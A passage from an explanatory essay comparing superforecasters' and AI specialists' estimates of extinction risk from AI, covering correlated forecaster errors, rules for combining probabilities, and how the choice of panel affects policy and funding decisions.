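| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The columns match the sizes of three groups: the AI specialists in the tournament (about 30), its superforecasters, and the researchers who answered the main question in the 2023 survey. If the correlation were 0.3 in each group, each would be worth about three independent people. Nobody knows the real correlations, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answers. But even a small correlation makes a panel's size a poor reason to prefer it.

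Adding people who make different mistakes would help more. If the superforecaster and specialist panels were each worth three independent opinions, and one panel's errors were unrelated to the other's, together they would be worth six. That is a reason to consider both panels even if one seems somewhat better.

### The case for the superforecasters

Superforecasters have a measured forecasting record, and they weren't chosen for their opinions about existential risk. Karger, who was a superforecaster before he studied them, said the Good Judgment Project showed that in some fields ordinary people could forecast as accurately as experts, and maybe more accurately.

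Superforecasters' habit of starting with how often similar things have happened may also protect them from being swayed by vivid stories. Each step added to a story about how AI kills everyone makes that particular story less likely, even though the detail can make it more convincing. A five-step story in which each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before has only a 17% chance of happening (0.7^5).

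Practice with small probabilities may matter as well. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. A specialist who isn't used to probabilities might similarly say 3% to mean "very unlikely", when one in a thousand would better express what she believes.

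Lack of practice doesn't always lead to overestimates, though. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low. The superforecasters' experience doesn't guarantee accuracy on such small probabilities, because most research on forecasting skill uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%.

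### The case for the specialists

Specialists know more about how a disaster could happen. Even if each detailed story is unlikely, the total risk can be substantial because there may be many different routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance that at least one leads to disaster (1 − 0.98^10). Someone who knows only three of the ten would estimate about 6%. Superforecasters can learn about the other routes by reading, but they have to know what to look for.

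The question is also unlike those on which superforecasters built their track record. Karger thinks this favours specialists if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it. He mentioned forecasts of the highest spending on training a single AI system by 2024, which superforecasters put at $35 million and specialists at $65 million. In September 2024 he expected both figures to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off.

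But to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, an AI specialist also has to consider pathogens, food supplies, military systems and how governments behave in a crisis, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Specialist knowledge helped with only one of the two subjects in Tetlock's long-range study, so a reader might trust AI specialists about how capable AI will become without accepting their forecasts of how society will respond.

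### People who had to choose

When Rodriguez asked Karger which group deserved more weight, he declined to pick one. He said he already had strong beliefs about these risks and that the tournament hadn't changed them much, but he didn't say what they were. He also resisted taking a weighted average, because that assumes the truth lies between the two estimates. Both estimates could be too high, since people may exaggerate tiny probabilities, or both could be too low. He advised decision-makers to try both figures and to be less confident if their decision changes.

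After seeing the tournament's results, Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which was still far above either panel's. He normally allows himself to disagree with experts when they have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but neither seemed to apply here. He also wishes that people who deny the moon landings would defer to experts, and thought it would be hypocritical not to do so himself.

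Peter McCluskey's account of the debates made Alexander less willing to defer. He found it easy to defer to experts in the abstract, but much harder once he heard their arguments, because he already knew them and thought they were bad. He also joked that the superforecasters and specialists had set him an example by refusing to defer to each other.

Bad arguments are a legitimate reason to trust a panel less. But Alexander relied largely on McCluskey's account of the sceptics' case, and McCluskey was more worried about AI than most superforecasters and saw only a small part of the tournament. One of Alexander's readers suggested that how far to defer should depend on how hard the task is as well as on who the experts are. Pilots land planes reliably, but professional stock-pickers do no better than chance, even though they know far more than their clients. Forecasting extinction is at least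 as hard as picking stocks, which weakens the case for deferring to either panel.

The argument continued in 2026, after AI Impacts published its latest survey. Hanania pointed out that a non-expert can usually trust a consensus, but that AI researchers' estimates are too scattered to provide one. A reader who wants to defer to AI experts therefore still has to choose which ones.

The choice of panel now matters less for estimates of catastrophe than it did in 2022. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the medians for 2100 were 2.4% for superforecasters and 5% for experts, and any reasonable compromise is close to 3.5%. The survey had no question about extinction, so the tournament's 0.38% and 3% remain the best-known pair of extinction estimates.

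### Rules for combining estimates

The simplest way to give two panels equal weight is to average their probabilities. For 0.38% and 3%, the average is 1.69%. Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. This means turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), then multiplying the two odds, taking the square root, and turning the result back into a probability:

√(0.003814 × 0.030928) = 0.01086, and 0.01086 / 1.01086 = 1.07%

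The choice of rule matters more when the estimates are further apart. Suppose a reader puts the risk of extinction at 15% and learns that the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The table shows what her new estimate should be, depending on how much weight she gives theirs.

| Weight on the panel | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
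| 75% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 100% (full deference) | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense if the reader thinks that either she or the panel has the right figure but can't tell which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the overall risk is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 0.38%, or 7.7%. Lowering the panel's estimate further would hardly change the average, which would still be 7.5% if the panel had said one in a million.

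The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks she and the panel are both roughly estimating the same thing, and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The best estimate is then midway between the two, measured as a ratio. However, one extreme answer can dominate the result. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study initially put the risk of existential catastrophe at one in a billion. Giving his answer equal weight would move the reader from 15% to 0.0013%, although few people can tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a million.

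Full deference is defensible only if the panel has already considered everything her 15% estimate is based on and she has good reason to trust this panel over others.

With either rule, she also has to choose how much weight to give the panel, which depends partly on how correlated its members' errors are. Suppose she thinks she is as reliable as a typical superforecaster and that her errors are unrelated to theirs. If the 89 superforecasters were independent of each other, her opinion would be one of 90, and the geometric rule would give 0.40%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the panel counts as about 3.2 independent forecasters, so she should give it a weight of about 76%, and the rule gives 0.93%.

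Alexander didn't use a formula, and the weight his change implies depends on how we assume he averaged the superforecasters' estimate with his own. Moving from 33% to 22.5%, the middle of his new range, implies that he gave the superforecasters a weight of about a third if he averaged probabilities, but only about a tenth if he averaged log odds.

Neither rule can give a result outside the two estimates, yet sometimes the right answer is outside them. Suppose two panels both start at 10% and then find separate pieces of reassuring evidence, which take one to 3% and the other to 0.38%. A reader who has both pieces of evidence should be less worried than either panel. Her odds should be:

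(0.030928 × 0.003814) / 0.1111 = 0.00106, or a probability of about 0.11%

If both panels had instead started at 0.1% and each had found separate alarming evidence, the same calculation would give 10.5%. This fits Karger's warning that the truth may lie outside the panels' range. The tournament's two groups had read many of the same arguments, so their evidence overlapped a lot. But a reader can't tell from the two final figures how much evidence they shared or where each group started.

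### What depends on the choice

The two panels' estimates imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The compromise figures of 1.07% and 1.69% imply 86 million and 135 million. Many decisions would be the same under any of these estimates.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and a government values each life at $1 million. Extinction would kill eight billion people, a loss of $8,000 trillion. The measure is then worth up to about $3 trillion on the superforecasters' estimate (0.1 × 0.38% × $8,000 trillion) and up to $24 trillion on the specialists'. A $100 billion testing programme would be worth its cost on either estimate, but a $40 trillion ban would not. The choice of panel matters only for measures that cost between $3 trillion and $24 trillion, such as a long worldwide slowdown in AI development.

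Counting future generations raises both limits by the same factor. If everything lost in an extinction were worth 100 times as much as the lives of people now alive, the lower limit would be about $300 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Either panel's estimate would then justify almost any spending people could afford, provided it cut the risk by a tenth. One reader of Hanania's article similarly argued that policy should be much the same whether the estimate is 2% or 17%, and should aim to make extinction far less likely.

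The choice of panel also matters little for dividing a fixed budget between AI and nuclear risk, if the aim is to prevent extinction. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was 5.1 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and specialists thought 5.5 times. Karger suspects the two groups might also agree on many policies, such as making AI developers liable for the harm they cause, but the tournament didn't test this.

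In some cases the answer depends on which panel one defers to. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts to estimate the potential dangers of new biotechnology. By Clancy's calculation, the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, although the implied yearly death rates differ by a factor of only 20.

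With the specialists' figures, one version of Clancy's model counts against speeding up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but a funder who shares his model and trusts the specialists could reasonably refuse a grant that he would make.

### Forecasts that already assume people will act

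A low estimate can be a bad argument against regulation even if it is accurate. Many of the less worried participants in the tournament expected governments to restrict dangerous AI and companies to withhold it, so their estimates assume precautions that nobody had yet taken.

Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that governments will impose strict controls. She puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% if they do and 5.7% if they don't. Her overall estimate is:

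0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5.7% = 0.38%

A legislator who cites the forecaster's 0.38% as a reason to vote against the controls has misunderstood it. If the controls fail, her estimate is 5.7%, higher than the specialists' 3%. Similarly, a low number of deaths from fire is no reason for a city to close its fire stations. If governments rejected controls because of the panel's low forecast, they would make that forecast wrong.

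The specialists' 3% must also allow for some preventive action, so their estimate without controls would be higher. Neither figure measures the difference a particular law would make. To measure that, researchers would have to ask each panel for two estimates, one assuming the law passes and one assuming it doesn't.

Even then, the wording needs care. Governments are more likely to pass strict laws after a frightening incident, so a forecaster might give a higher risk if the law passes than if it fails, even when she thinks the law would help. Researchers could avoid this by asking her to assume that something unrelated to AI, such as a deal over farm subsidies, decided the vote.

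The Forecasting Research Institute asked roughly this kind of question in its 2025 study of biological risk. In a scenario where AI helps non-experts make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.85 percentage points lower with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders than without them. That difference roughly measures how much the experts thought the safeguards would reduce the risk, and a legislator can use it to decide whether the safeguards are worth their cost.
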